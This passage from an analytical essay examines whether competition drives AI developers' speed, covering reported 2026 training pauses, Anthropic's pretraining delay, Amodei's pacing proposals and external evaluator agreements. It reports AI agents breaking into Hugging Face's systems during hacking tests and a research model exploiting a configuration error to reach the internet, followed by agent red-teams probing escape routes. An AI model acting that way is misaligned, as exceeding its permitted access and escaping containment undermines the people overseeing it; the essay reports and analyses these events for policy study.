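Both policies assume that a developer loses something important if it slows down alone. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questions this assumption in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She argues that speed isn't necessarily in each company's interest just because many companies are building AI quickly. She compares the developers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can do the same. Whether a city should hurry depends on what is inside the horse, because a city that wins the race harms itself if its horse holds enemy soldiers.

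This disagreement depends on whether a catastrophe would cost the firm that caused it more than it cost the others, as the earlier example of three firms racing to build AGI shows. Each firm expected to lose $58 billion by racing and $75 billion by dropping out, because a catastrophe would cost every firm the same whoever caused it. If the firm responsible lost an extra $120 billion, racing would cost each firm another $20 billion on average, given a one in three chance of winning and a one in two chance of catastrophe. The total expected loss from racing would then be about $78 billion, so dropping out would be slightly better even if the other two firms continued.

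Grace's argument implies that developers could slow down, even with rivals just as close, if they came to see their own systems as more dangerous. In 2026 several developers did slow parts of their work while their rivals remained close. The argument doesn't show that competition has no effect on speed, because managers who wrongly believe they have to race will still race.

### The slowdowns of 2026

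| Developer and date | What it delayed | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Release of Mythos | Until June | Its hacking ability |
| OpenAI, August | Part of its training | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | A security incident and Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model gained internet access |
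| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No date given | More time needed to meet safety standards |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents. In July, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while being tested on their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites that incident as one reason for slowing down, along with early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, and OpenAI began releasing the model two days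 later.

OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems and repaired the weaknesses they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1, after 11 days.

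New precautions could delay OpenAI more than the two pauses, which together lasted 25 days. Constantin (2026) says in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring takes about 20 percent extra compute. If this applied to all its research, and OpenAI had no spare chips, it would have about 17 percent less compute for the research itself. With the diminishing returns that Gan assumes, progress would be about 9 percent slower, a delay of roughly a month over a year.

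OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra had a less direct effect on pace, because the frontier includes unreleased models. It could still slow later progress if OpenAI lost revenue or stopped its own researchers from using the model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited the decision as an example of pacing and said that new safety requirements were slowing the company's releases.

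Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model, is the clearest case of a company postponing frontier research without an incident prompting it. Anthropic moved the start from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company wanted to improve the security of the model's parameters and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

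The delay may be partly a response to the risk of theft. A rival that stole the model's parameters would have the finished model without doing any of the research, so Anthropic gave up time to protect its lead. Weak protection against theft can therefore slow a developer down even if it doesn't reduce the developer's profits.

The pauses were too short for any effect on the frontier to show up in Epoch AI's index. The index has risen by about 15 points a year, so a six-week pause corresponds to about 1.7 points and an 11-day pause to less than half a point. A pause would set the frontier back by that much only if the paused developer would otherwise have set the next record and its rivals did no better.

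A secure market position doesn't explain most of these decisions. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its pause hurt its competitive position and that it didn't know whether other developers applied comparable standards. Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns although it trailed the frontier. Anthropic postponed pretraining while it had close rivals, and it also paused some of its riskier training environments in the summer.

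Mythos fits that explanation better. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article from techtrenches.dev, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back. A developer with no lead would have had less time to wait before a rival released something similar. But Anthropic delayed a release, which doesn't show that a developer with a secure lead would do research more slowly.

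Expected regulation may also have reduced what developers lost by waiting. By August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, and Siegler counts this among the developments that could slow the industry. If a government might hold up a finished model, a developer gains less by finishing it early. But none of the companies gave this as its reason, and incidents better explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses.

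### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, that democratic governments and industry together control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first of these regardless of what its rivals did.

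In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added an outline for legislation in November, including speed limits on the use of AI to build better AI. He rejects a complete stop as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also acknowledges a conflict in Anthropic's strategy. A leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but he says with unusual directness that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic is encouraging two races at once, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence, and that the safety it aims for is still far from adequate.

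Anthropic has also said that it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. How far a wait sets a developer back depends on how much the new model speeds up research, because researchers can keep using the old one in the meantime. If the new model makes research 20 percent faster, a 14-day wait sets the developer back a little over two days, and a 60- to 90-day wait sets it back 10 to 15 days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the setbacks are 7 days and 30 to 45 days.

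Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the promise because the evaluators don't have the same access as employees. The evaluators' first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so they may make OpenAI safer but won't necessarily show rivals whether it has secretly sped up. In models of mutual restraint, firms need to know this about each other. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

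OpenAI answered Amodei's second essay within hours. InfoCom reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers could raise these limits as safety techniques improved, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before its models passed a limit. OpenAI argues that common standards would remove the disadvantage of being careful, but it does not say who would enforce them.

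A shared limit also requires a shared measure of capability. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' scores, but outsiders can't verify them. A developer that doubted its rivals' scores would have little reason to slow down because of them.

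### Why companies might say these things

Developers have reasons to exaggerate both the pressure they face and their own restraint. A company can point to a rival that would overtake it when it wants looser rules, and to its own caution when it wants to attract researchers. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. Siegler lists more cynical explanations for the slowdowns of 2026: the companies may want to keep newcomers out, control their spending before going public, or cope with a shortage of chips.

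The chip shortage plausibly explains how Anthropic could afford its delay, because it could use chips meant for pretraining to serve paying customers in the meantime. Saving money is a less convincing motive, because Anthropic can't cancel most of its computing contracts and would pay either way.

Techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. Anthropic also kept releasing models, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9. Investors don't seem to have considered the delay very costly. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning it became news, although index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

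Anthropic first disclosed to investors, in its October prospectus, that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect its models from theft. It also warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay happened, and stronger evidence than an essay, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. But the warning is about falling behind competitors, and it doesn't show how fast Anthropic would have moved without them.

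Employees might describe competitive pressure more frankly than their companies do. Siegler notes that some staff at leading developers have joined public calls to slow AI development. But people who sign such calls aren't a random sample of their colleagues, and their opposition to the pace doesn't show what causes it. Better evidence would come from an anonymous survey of staff about particular decisions, such as whether a rival's release had changed the date of a training run, its staffing, or only when the company announced the result.
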